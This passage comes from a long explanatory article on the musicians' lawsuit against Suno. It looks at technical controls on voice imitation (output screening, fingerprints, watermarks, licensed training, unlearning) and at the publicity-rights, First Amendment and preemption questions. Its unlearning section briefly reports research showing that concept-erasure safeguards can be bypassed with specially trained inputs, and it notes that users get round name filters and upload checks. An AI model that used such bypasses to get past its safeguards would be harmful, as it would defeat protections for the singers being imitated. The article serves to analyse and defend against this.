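| Name and tags | Tags alone | Invented name and tags | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 5 | The singer's name makes the songs more like him |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | The tags are enough to produce the likeness |
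| 20 | 6 | 19 | Any name changes how Suno uses the tags |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | Listeners cannot tell which singer's name or tags went in |

The first outcome would contradict Suno's claim that a name becomes only a general description of style. The second would be consistent with that claim but would mean that replacing names doesn't prevent imitation. The fourth would support Suno, unless the ten singers have nearly the same tags and those tags always lead the model to imitate the most prominent one. Listeners might then choose him for 40 of the 50 songs and still score 5. To detect this, the experimenters should count how often listeners choose each singer. They should also include a few real songs by little-known singers in the same genre, to check that listeners aren't just choosing the most famous name when they are unsure.

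Listeners could also be recognising the guitar playing instead of the voice, so a second group would hear only the vocals. If the score fell from 20 to 6, the songs would probably have the singer's style without his voice, which is level 2. If it stayed near 20, the songs would reach level 3.

Testing level 4 requires a different question, because people can recognise an impression of a singer without believing it is the real singer. The experimenters would mix the Suno songs with little-known genuine recordings by the same ten singers and ask listeners which ones are real.

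## Controls that act on the song, the voice or the training data

If a listening test showed that the tags alone lead Suno's model to one singer's voice, catching more names would not help that singer. Suno would instead have to check the finished song, restrict the voices that users bring to the system, or change what the model has learned.

### Screening the finished song

Output screening checks the finished audio, instead of the prompt, before the user receives it. To screen for voices, Suno would need a register of protected singers and a singer-recognition model to convert genuine recordings of each one into a vector. Software would separate the vocals of each new song from the backing, convert them to a vector with the same model, and compare that vector with every entry in the register. If a similarity score passed a set threshold, Suno could withhold the song or generate another.

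The software would ignore the prompt, so users could not get around it with misspelled names or detailed descriptions. It would also catch likenesses that nobody had asked for.

The difficulty is the number of comparisons. Suppose that the register holds 10,000 singers and the software wrongly matches two different singers in 0.1% of comparisons. (Both numbers are invented.) Each song then produces about ten false matches:

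10,000 × 0.001 = 10

If the comparisons were independent, only about one innocent song in 22,000 would avoid a false match (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Real errors cluster, because an ordinary baritone resembles many more singers on the register than a very unusual voice does, so some songs would pass without a match while others matched fifty people. Even so, Suno could not block every song with a match and still have a usable product.

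To stop only 1% of innocent songs, the software would need a false-match rate of about one in a million. A higher threshold can achieve that, but it also lets more real likenesses through. The scores that the *Tutti* researchers reported for pairs of vocal clips give a rough idea of how many, if they follow bell curves:

| Threshold | Different singers wrongly matched | False matches per song, with 10,000 singers | Same-singer pairs correctly matched |
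|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 22% | 2,200 | 75% |
| 0.74 | 0.11% | 11 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 1% |

At the strictest setting, the software would miss 99% of genuine recordings of a registered singer, and presumably even more imitations. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because bell curves are unreliable at the extremes and a whole song contains more evidence than a short clip. But Torres and colleagues' best error rate for singing, 2.16%, would still produce 216 false matches per song.

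Screening is much more practical when Suno knows which singer to check for. If a user types Héctor Lavoe's name, the artist-name filter has already identified him, so Suno could compare the resulting song with Lavoe alone. A threshold of 0.4 would then be tolerable. It would wrongly reject 22% of songs, but the user would only have to wait for another one, and Suno would generate about 1.3 songs for each one it released (1 ÷ 0.78).

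Generating another song helps less when the model strongly favours one voice. In the invented country example, 60% of the songs made from a detailed description resembled the same singer. Suppose Suno discovered this in testing and screened those songs for his voice at the same threshold. Out of every 100 songs, it would release 15 that resemble him (25% of 60) and 31 that don't (78% of 40). About a third of the released songs would still resemble him, and Suno would have to generate more than two songs for each one it released.

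Checking songs against a register of singers would take little computing power. If Suno generated 10 million songs a day, a register of 10,000 singers would require 100 billion comparisons, each with about 1,000 multiplications. One modern graphics processor can do that in seconds, although separating the vocals would take longer.

Building the register is harder because its entries would be voiceprints, which the plaintiffs say a company cannot capture in Illinois without written consent. Suno might therefore be able to enrol only singers who agreed, which would leave out anyone who had never heard of the register. The register would also not protect Eduardo Calle's saxophone playing, and it could block a user whose own voice resembles a registered singer's.

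Suno may be working on something similar. AI Musicpreneur reported in June 2026 that the company was building "impersonation detection" along with measures against spam, though the phrase could also refer to detecting accounts that pose as artists. The screening that *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) described in September applies to uploaded audio and lyrics.

### Fingerprints and uploads

Audio fingerprinting detects copied recordings, not similar voices. One common method, made famous by the song-identification app Shazam, charts how loud each frequency is from moment to moment and keeps only the strongest peaks. It then records pairs of peaks, such as one at 1,000 hertz followed 0.4 seconds later by one at 1,500 hertz. Any single pair might occur in thousands of songs, but if hundreds of pairs from an upload occur in a known recording with the same spacing, the upload almost certainly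 contains that recording. Because fingerprinting combines many small matches, it is far more reliable than voice comparison, which produces one approximate score.

A new song in a perfect copy of Elvis Presley's voice would have different notes at different times, so its peaks would not line up with those of any Presley record. Even two performances of "Hound Dog" by Presley himself would have different fingerprints.

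Shulman wrote in August that Suno screens uploads with help from Audible Magic, which identifies recordings, and Musixmatch, which holds a large database of lyrics. These checks can protect voices indirectly. A user who can't get a singer by name might upload the singer's isolated vocals and have Suno build a song around them, and Audible Magic could catch the upload if the recording is in its database. It would probably miss an unreleased demo, a phone recording of a concert or a good impressionist. The heise online test found Suno's upload checks easy to get round, which suggests that altered copies of well-known recordings can also get through. The checks will also flag musicians who upload their own released songs, unless Suno has a way to confirm who they are.

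### Saved voices

Suno's Voices feature lets paying users record themselves and generate songs in their own voice. It includes a consent step because users could otherwise submit a recording of someone else. The weakest consent step is a box to tick. A stronger one displays a random phrase for the user to read aloud and checks whether the same person is singing in the submitted recording. That takes one comparison instead of 10,000, so false matches matter much less. But matching speech to singing is difficult, and a user could have voice-cloning software read the phrase in the singer's voice.

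Checking the user's identity does not help when the voice comes from a song that Suno generated. The plaintiffs made a song using The Chicks' name, saved the voice from it, and used that voice for the Ford jingle. The voice did not belong to the user, and Suno would say it did not belong to The Chicks either, so the software had nobody's consent to check.

The point when a user saves a voice would still be a good time to screen it. A saved voice can do more harm than a single song because people can reuse it. Users presumably save far fewer voices than they generate songs, so Suno could compare each voice with the whole register and have a person listen to the closest matches.

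### Rules and watermarks

Suno's Community Guidelines, updated in August 2026, prohibit using anyone's voice or likeness without permission, as well as "deceptive audio presented as authentic". According to Shulman, staff look for violations and investigate reports from users. Penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban, and Suno may refer serious cases to the authorities.

These rules probably deter some people from publishing fake songs by famous singers. They work less well for private imitations, because other people rarely hear them and so can't report them. Shulman wrote that much of the music people make on Suno may never be released publicly. The rules also barely cover a user who asks for a gravelly country baritone and unknowingly gets a particular singer's voice.

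A watermark is a pattern hidden in the audio that shows where it came from. In a simple version, a secret key determines a long sequence of tiny increases and decreases in the signal, each equal to about 1% of its typical size. To find the pattern, software multiplies each number in the recording by the matching number in the sequence and adds up the results. In unmarked music the products mostly cancel out. In a marked song they accumulate, and after N numbers the total stands above the random variation by about

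0.01 × √N standard deviations

Ten seconds of audio at 48,000 numbers a second gives 0.01 × √480,000, or about 6.9. Chance would produce a result that large less than once in a hundred billion tries, so a pattern too faint to hear can be easy to detect. (The calculation treats the music as random noise, and real systems are more complicated.)

Suno promised in August that its watermarks would not affect the listening experience, so an imitation with a watermark sounds the same as one without. The watermark can help a streaming service establish that a fake song came from Suno. If it includes an identifier for the song, it can also help Suno find the account responsible. Suno also plans to use fingerprints so that other platforms can recognise its songs. Neither tool helps unless someone checks the recording, and heavy processing can damage a watermark.

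Download limits work at the same late stage. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) reported that Suno had capped how many songs subscribers can download each month. The cap makes it harder to flood streaming services, but a fake advertisement needs only one download.

### Training on licensed music

Suno made a more fundamental change on 9 September 2026, when it launched version 6 and retired its earlier models. Jack Brody, its chief product officer, told Music Business Worldwide that the company had trained version 6 "entirely from scratch" on different data, with no recordings from Universal or Sony. He told Axios that the training data combined licensed Warner music with data from Suno's users. At launch, Suno had only begun adding BMG's music, and recordings from Believe and its distribution service TuneCore were still to come.

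Leaving a singer's recordings out of the training data is the most direct way to stop a model from learning the voice. It works less well if the data includes tribute acts or other singers who sound similar. It also doesn't protect singers whose recordings are in the licensed catalogue. Brody said that Warner decided which music to hand over, so a Warner singer's voice could be in version 6 even if no other singer's is.

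The user data may also lead version 6 to imitate singers. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that this data consists of signs of which of a prompt's two songs the user preferred, not audio that users uploaded. A preference means little without the songs it compares, so the software that learns from it probably has to process songs made by the older models. If users often chose the version with a voice like Buddy Guy's, Suno's tuning could push version 6 towards such voices. The effect would be far weaker than training on his recordings, since each choice conveys at most one bit of information.

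Training directly on the older models' songs would have a stronger effect, because those songs could contain close imitations. Suno's terms of service allow it to use submissions and generated songs to improve its models, but it may not have done so for version 6. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the two companies have accused Suno in a new lawsuit of indirectly training version 6 on unlicensed music.

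In their amended complaint, the musicians respond to the licensing argument by saying that a record company's licence does not cover a performer's identity, and by presenting new tests. Brody told Axios that Suno still blocks users from directly requesting a song in the likeness of a known artist, but the musicians say that in these tests version 6 accepted every name they tried.

Franz Nicolay plays accordion and keyboards and has been a member of the theatrical punk band the World/Inferno Friendship Society. Given only his name, version 6 made an accordion-led song with a description that, as 송 reports it, combines theatrical folk-punk with cabaret. That description is much narrower than a genre tag, and the song could reach level 2 on the scale of likeness if listeners who know the genre connected it with him.

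The plaintiffs typed Willie Colón's name without its accent. Version 6 still made salsa built around the trombone, his instrument, and restored the accent in some of the lyrics. The software must therefore have linked the name to him. However, a language model that writes lyrics would have learned the correct spelling from ordinary text, while a music model trained only on audio would not be expected to.

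Both examples are therefore strong evidence that version 6 still responds to names, but weak evidence that its music model has learned either man's sound. 송 and Houghton describe the instruments, genres and lyrics in these songs, but neither reports a resemblance to a singing voice.

The new results for The Chicks show this more clearly. Emily Strayer plays the banjo, and her name produced a song with "rolling banjo". Martie Maguire plays the fiddle, and her name produced Texas country and a piece called "Fiddle Dance". The band made its best-known albums for labels owned by Sony, whose recordings Suno says it left out of the training data. If that is true, version 6 connected both women with their instruments without learning from those albums, most likely through a language model's general knowledge. Licensed training data would then have little effect on whether a name works as a prompt,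 even if it made the voices much less like the real singers'.

Comparing songs from before and after the change in training data could test whether it reduced imitation. Outsiders can no longer make new songs with version 5.5, but the plaintiffs have songs they made with the old models and say they have since entered the same names in version 6. Listeners who know Buddy Guy's singing could hear the old and new vocals in random order, mixed with vocals by other blues singers. If version 6 sounded much less like him, the new training data would be the most likely reason, although Suno changed other parts of the system at the same time.

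According to Brody, the change reduced quality only slightly. He told Music Business Worldwide that many of the things that make the models better are "actually not the data" but research and tuning. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he is right, this weakens any argument that a good music generator has to learn from every singer. The main expense is paying rightsholders, who receive a share of Suno's revenue.

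### Removing a voice from a trained model

A singer might not object until after a company has trained its model. Deleting the singer's recordings from the training set then doesn't change the model's weights. Retraining without the recordings would remove their influence, but retraining for every objection would be very expensive. Unlearning methods are meant to get a similar result by adjusting the existing weights.

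Researchers have done much of this work on image generators, often under the name of concept erasure. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) presents a method that uses the model's own response to a word. At each step, a diffusion model predicts what noise to remove. The researchers compare its prediction with and without a word such as "Van Gogh", then train it towards this target whenever the word appears:

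target = without − η × (with − without)

η sets the strength of the erasure. If the word raises one number in the prediction from 5 to 7 and η is 1, the new target is 3, so the word now moves the picture away from Van Gogh's style by as much as it used to move it towards that style.

The method requires a word that the model has learned to associate with the voice. If Suno is right that its music model never learned artists' names, erasing "Tom Waits" would change nothing, because his voice would still be in the weights. Suno would have to identify the voice by its sound.

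*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) describes a way to make a speech model stop copying particular speakers. The researchers worked with a system that copies a speaker from a short sample. Without a sample, the original model reads text in a more or less random voice. They trained the new model to produce that kind of output whenever it received a sample of a speaker it was meant to forget. It stopped reproducing those speakers and continued to copy others well. A similar method could suit Suno's uploads and saved voices, where the user also supplies a sample. It would be less suited to a text prompt that happens to lead to a singer, because there is no sample to trigger the change.

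Results for music are at an earlier stage. *No Encore* (2025) applied existing unlearning methods to a text-to-music model and presented its findings as preliminary. The goal was to make the model forget part of its training data without losing quality, which is different from removing one singer's voice.

Erased material can also come back. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) showed that specially trained inputs could recover erased concepts without changing the model's weights. The erasure methods had blocked the usual way to reach a concept but left much of it in the model. This attack requires access to the model's internal inputs, which Suno's customers don't have, so erasure might be harder to get around on Suno than on a model that people can download. But users make millions of songs from varied descriptions, and some of them could recover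 erased material by accident.

Erasing a singer from a model is also difficult because the model represents him through features that it uses for other singers, such as a nasal tone or a slow vibrato. Removing enough of these features to make Lavoe unrecognisable might damage the model's ability to generate other salsa singers, but removing only what is unique to him might leave a voice that many listeners still take for his. Developers cannot completely erase a singer with an ordinary voice if the model must still generate similar voices.

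It makes sense to judge unlearning by the songs a model produces afterwards, not by whether its developer deleted the recordings. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) takes a similar position in its title. A developer that claimed to have removed a voice could run the same listening test before and after the removal, with prompts that include the singer's name, close descriptions and uploaded samples.

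### Opt-in licences

Suno's agreements with the music industry involve two kinds of permission, one to train on recordings and another to offer a musician's identity as part of a product. For the second kind, the announcement of the Warner deal, in Barchart's *Warner Music Group and Suno forge groundbreaking partnership*, said that artists and songwriters would be able to choose whether AI songs may use their names, likenesses, voices or compositions. Brody's remark that Warner chose the training music suggests that the company, not each singer, gave permission to train.

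The Believe agreement gives individual musicians a clearer role. Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models* reported that the models will include music from "participating" artists and labels, and that artists who consent will be paid and can choose separately whether to join new products.

Most of those products have not been released yet. Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models* quoted Brody as saying that the partnerships will let people remix music from participating artists, including those at Warner and BMG. Axios described an early experiment in which the singer Ali Gatie lets fans change the lyrics and production of his songs. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* noted that labels have begun to earn money while artists have to wait for the new products.

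Udio has licences from Universal, Warner, the independent-label group Merlin and the publisher Kobalt, and it does not let users take songs off its platform. The *Class Action Complaint* quotes a description of Udio's planned service, which would let users make remixes, covers and new songs with the voices of artists who opt in and are credited and paid. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that Suno could have asked musicians first. Keeping songs on the platform also limits the damage from any imitation that gets past the controls, because nobody can easily use it in an advertisement. However, it also restricts people who want to release what they make, which is one reason Suno has argued against this approach.

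Opt-in makes names easier to manage because a service could keep a short list of singers who have agreed and refuse or replace every other name it recognises. The service would still have the problem of recognising obscure names. Opt-in would also give fans a lawful way to get a voice they want, so fewer of them might try to get round the filter.

A singer who declines benefits less. Declining keeps the singer's official voice out of the product, but it doesn't change what the music model can generate from a description. The singer would still depend on the artist-name filter and whatever screening Suno adds, and might have to provide voice recordings to a company they had refused to work with. Someone else who sounds very similar could also opt in, and a company could hardly reject that person because of the resemblance.

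Session musicians may have no real choice. Most of the albums Eduardo Calle has played on came out under other people's names. A label that licenses one of those albums for training licenses his saxophone playing along with the star's voice, and an opt-in offered only to the star would give him no say.

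## What the law asks about: the name, the song or the model

Calle may be able to object even without an opt-in, because a company that owns a recording does not automatically own the identity of everyone who plays on it. The musicians' suit depends on this distinction. It also matters for Suno's fourth claim, that a song has only style in common with an artist's work and nobody owns style. The plaintiffs agree that nobody owns style, but state laws give people some control over their names, voices and other identifying features, and a song can contain those too.

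### Copyright and the right of publicity

A recorded song usually has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. Neither covers the singer's voice. Under section 114(b) of the federal Copyright Act, the copyright in a recording extends only to the actual sounds on it, so anyone may make a new recording that imitates those sounds. A film company that hired a singer to remake Isbell's "Cover Me Up" would need a licence for the composition but not for his recording, even if nobody noticed the difference. If the singer imitated Isbell's voice on a new song, the company would not need a copyright licence from Isbell or his label.

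Suno has relied on this rule since the independent musician Anthony Justice sued it for copyright infringement. Suno (2025) asked the court to dismiss the claim that its songs are unauthorised adaptations of musicians' recordings, arguing that a soundalike infringes only if it borrows actual sounds. The judge found the copyright claims plausible enough to continue, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026).

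The right of publicity is a matter of state law. New York passed the first statute in 1903, and other states have since passed their own or left the matter to judges. According to the *Class Action Complaint*, California requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity without consent, gained an advantage from it and caused an injury.

States differ over which parts of an identity count. The differences affect whether a singer could sue over an imitation that Suno produced without receiving a name:

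| Law | What it covers | Does it reach an imitated voice with no name? |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts statute | Name, portrait or picture | Probably not |
| Florida statute | Name, portrait, photograph or other likeness | Doubtful |
| New York statute | Name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice | Yes, according to one federal judge |
| Illinois statute | Any attribute that identifies the person to an ordinary listener | Yes, if listeners recognise the singer |
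| Pennsylvania statute | Identifying attributes, including close imitations of them | Yes, if the singer's identity has commercial value |
| California common law | Identity in general | Yes, if the voice is widely known and the imitation deliberate |

Calle lives in Florida, where the statute mentions neither voices nor saxophones.

### Three cases about advertisements

The best-known cases on imitated voices come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In the mid-1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a commercial. Her manager refused, so the agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The agency had a licence for the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture. People who knew Midler's singing thought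 they were hearing her.

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the court held that an advertiser commits a tort (a civil wrong for which a person can sue) under California law if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

Tom Waits, who refused on principle to make commercials, won a similar case over a Doritos commercial. The advertising agency for Frito-Lay, which makes Doritos, based a jingle on his song "Step Right Up" and hired a musician who performed Waits impressions. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. The jury had to decide whether the advertisers had imitated Waits's voice "rather than simply his style", so the court accepted the distinction that Suno relies on but left the jury to apply it to the jingle.

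*White v. Samsung* (1992) concerned a magazine advertisement for video recorders, which imitated no voice. It showed a robot in a blonde wig, a gown and jewellery beside a board like the one on the game show "Wheel of Fortune". The robot was obviously not Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show, but the details together left little doubt that it represented her. The Ninth Circuit allowed White's claim that Samsung had exploited her identity to go to trial, and a jury awarded her $403,000.

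Michigan law may reach almost as far. The plaintiffs cite a 1983 case in which the comedian Johnny Carson objected to a company called Here's Johnny Portable Toilets, and an appeals court held that a catchphrase could identify him without his name or picture. They report that Suno turned the prompt "MC Hammer" into a song called "Hammer Time", Hammer's catchphrase.

Under these decisions, a song at level 1 on the scale of likeness can still lead to a publicity claim. "Glovebox Moonwalk" is close to the facts of *White* because its glove and moonwalk point to Michael Jackson even if the singing does not. But *White* has prominent critics, including Judge Alex Kozinski, who wanted the full court to reconsider the decision. He argued that it gave celebrities control over anything that reminds the public of them and left too little for everyone else to use.

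### Songs made on request

These companies all used someone's identity to sell something else, such as cars, crisps or toilets. They chose whom to evoke, and in *Midler* and *Waits* they broadcast the result. On Suno the user chooses. The person who typed "m i c h a e l j a c k s o n" was already thinking of Jackson before the glove appeared. The user also wants the song itself, and often nobody else hears it.

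The plaintiffs call conventional advertising "push" because it pushes an identity at the public, and Suno's product "pull" because Suno builds identities into a service and lets customers pull them out by name. They argue that this is just a more efficient kind of appropriation. The argument fits laws that cover the use of an identity in products as well as in advertising. It fits other laws less well. The plaintiffs themselves say that Florida also requires direct promotion and that Georgia also requires something like pure financial gain.

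A user can also turn a song into an advertisement, as the plaintiffs did when they made a Ford jingle with Suno's imitation of The Chicks. If Ford broadcast it, the facts would be close to *Midler*, and Suno would be in roughly the position of Ula Hedwig, the singer who imitated Midler. Midler sued Ford and its advertising agency but not Hedwig. A court might treat Suno differently, because Suno sells a tool for making such jingles to millions of people and grants paying customers commercial rights in the results.

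Suno's own marketing is a simpler matter. Klein notes that the company withdrew an advertisement involving Mary J. Blige after learning that she had not authorised it. The artist-name filter checks users' prompts, so it doesn't stop Suno from using singers' names in its own advertisements.

### The plaintiffs' argument

Reduced to its premises, the argument in the musicians' complaint is:

1. A musician's identity includes the musician's name and the traits by which listeners recognise that person.
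2. Suno's product stores those traits, and typing the name retrieves them.
3. Suno does this for commercial gain, because it sells access to the product.
4. The musicians did not consent, and a record company's licence is no substitute for their consent.
5. The wrong does not depend on any song matching a recording, or even on the imitation being good.

Few people would dispute that a name is part of an identity. The claim that the music model stores the link between Jon Langford's name and punk-flavoured country is much less certain, because that link could be in a separate language model.

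The plaintiffs may not need to settle this to win on the name alone, because either way a customer types Langford's name and Suno's product uses it to make a song. They say that a name on a streaming service points "outward" to the musician's own records, while on Suno it points "inward" to something the product can do.

The distinction is persuasive when the artist's name strongly shapes the song, but less so when Suno openly replaces "taylor swift" with four genre tags. A record-shop assistant who sends a customer asking for Tom Waits to the blues section is also using Waits's name in business, and nobody would expect the shop to pay Waits.

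The plaintiffs plausibly support the commercial premise by arguing that names make the service more useful and so give customers more reason to subscribe. They also argue that Suno advertised musicians' identities when it boasted of training on essentially all the music on the internet, but that boast doesn't identify any particular musician.

The claim that quality doesn't matter rests largely on *White*, where the likeness was a robot in a wig. This claim helps plaintiffs who are suing over poor imitations, but it is also the part of the case that departs furthest from earlier ones. Mehta calls the theory ambitious in *Jason Isbell Sues Suno, Claiming AI Music Platform Exploits Musicians' Identities*, because the court would have to find that Suno used someone's identity without a photograph, a direct clone of the voice or an exact recording. When Mehta wrote, no court had decided whether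 publicity laws apply to AI training and generated music in this way.

### Whether a recording licence covers identity

The plaintiffs' best evidence that a recording licence does not cover identity comes from Suno's own partners. Warner's opt-in for names, likenesses and voices would make little sense if a licence for the recordings already covered them. BMG described choice as the guiding principle of its deal. Complete Music Update also concluded that, if the suit describes Suno's conduct accurately, the company needs explicit consent from the artists, directly or through their labels.

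The phrase "through their labels" could matter. Recording contracts commonly let a label use an artist's name and picture to promote the artist's records, which is much narrower than letting a software company generate new singing. But a contract can grant more, and a label could ask for AI rights when it signs a new artist. The plaintiffs allow for this by excluding from the class anyone who personally gave written consent, and by limiting the claims of musicians with licensed recordings to rights those musicians did not sign away. A judge would have to examine the contracts, which may differ between musicians, so the issue is hard to decide for a whole class at once.

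### The First Amendment

Suno's lawyers argue that naming an artist to describe a sound is protected speech. For the person typing a prompt, that is surely right in most cases. Musicians often describe sounds by naming other musicians, and "Chicago blues like Buddy Guy" conveys more than a paragraph of adjectives would.

The lawyers' comparison with a producer who asks a studio musician for a Jason Isbell vibe helps Suno less than it seems to. Ford's agency gave Ula Hedwig the same kind of instruction. The instruction was lawful, but a court could still hold the agency and Ford responsible for the resulting commercial.

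The plaintiffs reply that they object to what Suno did "upstream", before any user spoke. They say Suno designed, trained and sold a system in which names work as keys, and that the First Amendment does not protect this commercial conduct. Their argument about upstream conduct is stronger than their argument that the conduct is unprotected because it is commercial. Publishers keep First Amendment protection when they sell novels and newspapers for profit, so charging for a service does not settle whether Suno is protected.

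Courts have weighed free expression against publicity rights in other interactive products. Electronic Arts made college football video games whose players had the height, weight, skin colour and shirt number of real athletes but not their names. Users could edit the players and load lists of real names that other people had compiled. In a 2013 case led by the former quarterback Sam Keller, the Ninth Circuit considered whether the company had transformed the athletes' likenesses into something new. It ruled that the First Amendment did not block Keller's claim, because the game showed him doing what he was known for, playing football.

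Electronic Arts' defence failed even though its football game left out the players' names and let users change the players. Like the game, a Suno song that most listeners took for Tom Waits singing would show a real person doing what he is known for. But the game's players matched real people in many measured details, while "Paper Bell" has new words, a new tune and a voice that could belong to many Americana singers. Suno's defence is therefore much stronger for songs at levels 1 and 2 than at levels 3 and 4.

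### Copyright law and state claims

Suno's other main argument is preemption, the doctrine that federal law overrides state law in certain areas. The company says that Congress chose not to protect artistic style, and that musicians should therefore not be able to get that protection through state law. Klein quotes Suno's warning about "a shadow state law IP regime".

The Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, a state claim that concerns the kind of thing copyright covers, such as a song or a recording, and asserts a right equivalent to one of copyright's own, such as the right to make copies. A court can also reject a state claim that does not meet both conditions if it would obstruct what Congress intended. Suno's point about style is closer to this broader kind of preemption.

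The plaintiffs answer that they claim no style, and they say every count survives on three independent grounds: an identity is not a work of authorship, the identity right and the recording copyright often belong to different people, and Congress expressly preserved state laws on matters outside copyright. But the third ground depends on the first, because it applies only if an identity is outside copyright. Separate ownership doesn't prove much either, because a song and a recording of it often have different owners and federal copyright law governs both.

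The argument that identity is not a work of authorship is much stronger, and a recent ruling about AI supports it. David Greene, a former NPR host, sued Google over the default male voice in NotebookLM, a product that turns documents into podcasts. He alleges that the voice imitates his own. Google argued that copyright law overrode the claims because Greene was complaining about copies of his recordings. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026), the court disagreed, finding that the claims concerned the imitated voice the product put out, not the recordings that went in. The court reasoned that a recording can capture a particular performance but not the whole of a voice. It also rejected Google's argument that *Midler* applies only to human impersonators.

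In this ruling, the court decided only whether the case belonged in state or federal court, and Google had to overcome a strong presumption in favour of state court. Nobody has yet decided whether the voice resembles Greene's.

Copyright law is more likely to override, or preempt, claims that involve a particular photograph or recording. The singer Debra Laws lost a publicity claim in 2006 after her record company licensed a sample of her recording for a Jennifer Lopez song. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright law preempted her claim because it was about the use of a copyrighted recording. Tushnet (2026), in *court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented to being in ad*, discusses a July 2026 decision that a model's claim was also preempted. The model, Delacruz, had posed for a swimwear campaign and allegedly agreed only to social media use, but the company put the photographs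 on billboards. Tushnet, a law professor, would probably have decided otherwise, at least on the broader kind of preemption. It seems the appeals court in Chicago would have too. In 2005 it let a model named June Toney sue L'Oréal over packaging that carried her photograph after her consent had run out.

Suno's defence in the copyright cases is that its songs contain no samples of anyone's recordings. The plaintiffs point out that the songs are therefore new recordings "by Suno's own account of its technology", which makes their claims look more like Midler's than Laws's. Suno can't easily argue both that its songs take nothing from existing recordings and that a complaint about the voice in them is really a complaint about copying recordings.

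The argument is weaker for the other half of the plaintiffs' case. They object to what happens when someone types a name, but they also say Suno appropriated their identities by extracting identifying traits from recordings in training. That claim concerns the system's input, and the *Greene* ruling depended on the difference between input and output. Suno can fairly argue that extracting information from recordings involves copying them, and that copyright law should decide when a company may do so.

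The musicians sued in Massachusetts, where Ninth Circuit decisions are persuasive but not binding.

### What a working filter would change

A filter that reliably caught every name would weaken the claim about accepting names the most. The original complaint defines most of its proposed groups of plaintiffs as musicians whose names "are or have been accepted as prompts in Suno". If Suno refused every name from tomorrow, nobody new would join those groups, and a judge would have less reason to order the company to change its product. Musicians whose names Suno accepted in the past would keep their claims, because the definition includes the words "or have been".

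The legal effect also depends on what the filter does with a name. When Suno refused "foo fighters", the user got nothing by entering the name. Suno now replaces names with tags, so the user still gets a song because of the name, and the plaintiffs cite the salsa song generated in response to Héctor Lavoe's name as an example of the problem. Suno answers that the tags contain only style, which is a reasonable argument for three genre labels but a weaker one for a long description of how one person sings. Replacing names instead of refusing them may have pleased customers, but Suno gave up its clearest legal defence by doing so.

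Even if the filter caught every artist's name, a singer could still bring a claim over the voice in the finished song. Ford's commercial never mentioned Midler. Blocking real names also would not have protected the two voice actors in *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025). Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage alleged that an AI company hired them for what they thought were limited recording jobs, then sold clones of their voices under the invented names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

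The federal judge in New York dismissed the actors' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Trademark law protects what identifies the source of a product, and the law firm Fredrikson (2025) noted in its account of the ruling that a voice alone may not do that. But the judge let the actors continue under New York's publicity statute, which explicitly covers voices, and found that it could apply to a digital copy as well as a recording. The plaintiffs in the Suno case also cite the decision because the judge treated the use of the voices in online tutorials and investor presentations as use for advertising and trade. Their evidence against Suno is less direct, since the tutorials they describe came from paid marketing partners and they only infer that the company showed imitations to investors.

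*Lovo* is a weaker precedent for songs that resemble a singer by accident, because the company allegedly set out to copy two particular people, and its customers could select each voice from a menu. In a case closer to ordinary use, a writer for the Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review asked Suno for a lo-fi dancehall beat with lyrics about heartbreak in a club, and one of the results had a man singing in Jamaican Patois. The writer worried that Suno could face claims for appropriating a vocalist's likeness. Such a claim could arise if the voice resembled a real singer's, but under *Midler* the singer would have to be widely known and the imitation deliberate. A good filter would help Suno, because a company that tries to keep musicians' names out of its system can more easily say it did not intend to imitate any of them. That defence would be less convincing if a singer complained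 and Suno did nothing.

Requiring a widely known voice also excludes most musicians. Guy Forsyth probably could not win a case like Midler's, however close the imitation. Several of the state laws the plaintiffs cite do not require fame, which may be why their complaint emphasizes names more than voices.

### Voiceprints

The plaintiffs suing under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act say Suno broke the law as soon as it extracted and stored measurements of musicians' voices without written consent, before anyone typed a prompt. They define their group as living Illinois musicians whose voiceprints Suno collected, whether or not Suno accepts their names. Blocking every name would therefore not affect this claim.

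Keeping names out of the training metadata might matter a great deal. The act does not define a voiceprint. The plaintiffs compare Suno's processing with a bank's telephone system, which stores a sample of a customer's voice under the customer's name and uses it to check later calls. A codec's tokens hold enough detail to reproduce a voice, but so does an MP3 file, and few people would call that a voiceprint. The plaintiffs answer that Suno attached names to the data. If it did not, as the company says, the comparison with the bank is much weaker. The plaintiffs could still argue that the measurements would let a computer recognise a singer, since software can match two voices without knowing whose they are.

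The Illinois claims also face a difficulty over location, because Illinois courts generally apply the state's laws only to conduct that took place mainly in Illinois. To show that the court in Boston has authority over Suno, the plaintiffs write that the company directed every act they challenge from its Massachusetts headquarters. To bring the Illinois claims, they write that the violations occurred "primarily and substantially in Illinois", where the musicians live and made many of their recordings. Both statements could be true in some sense, but Suno's lawyers will surely argue that they conflict.

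The potential cost is considerable. The act allows $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Illinois amended it in 2024 so that a company which repeatedly collects the same person's data by the same method owes that person at most one payment. If 5,000 musicians qualified (an invented number), Suno would owe between $5 million and $25 million:

5,000 × $1,000 = $5 million

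5,000 × $5,000 = $25 million

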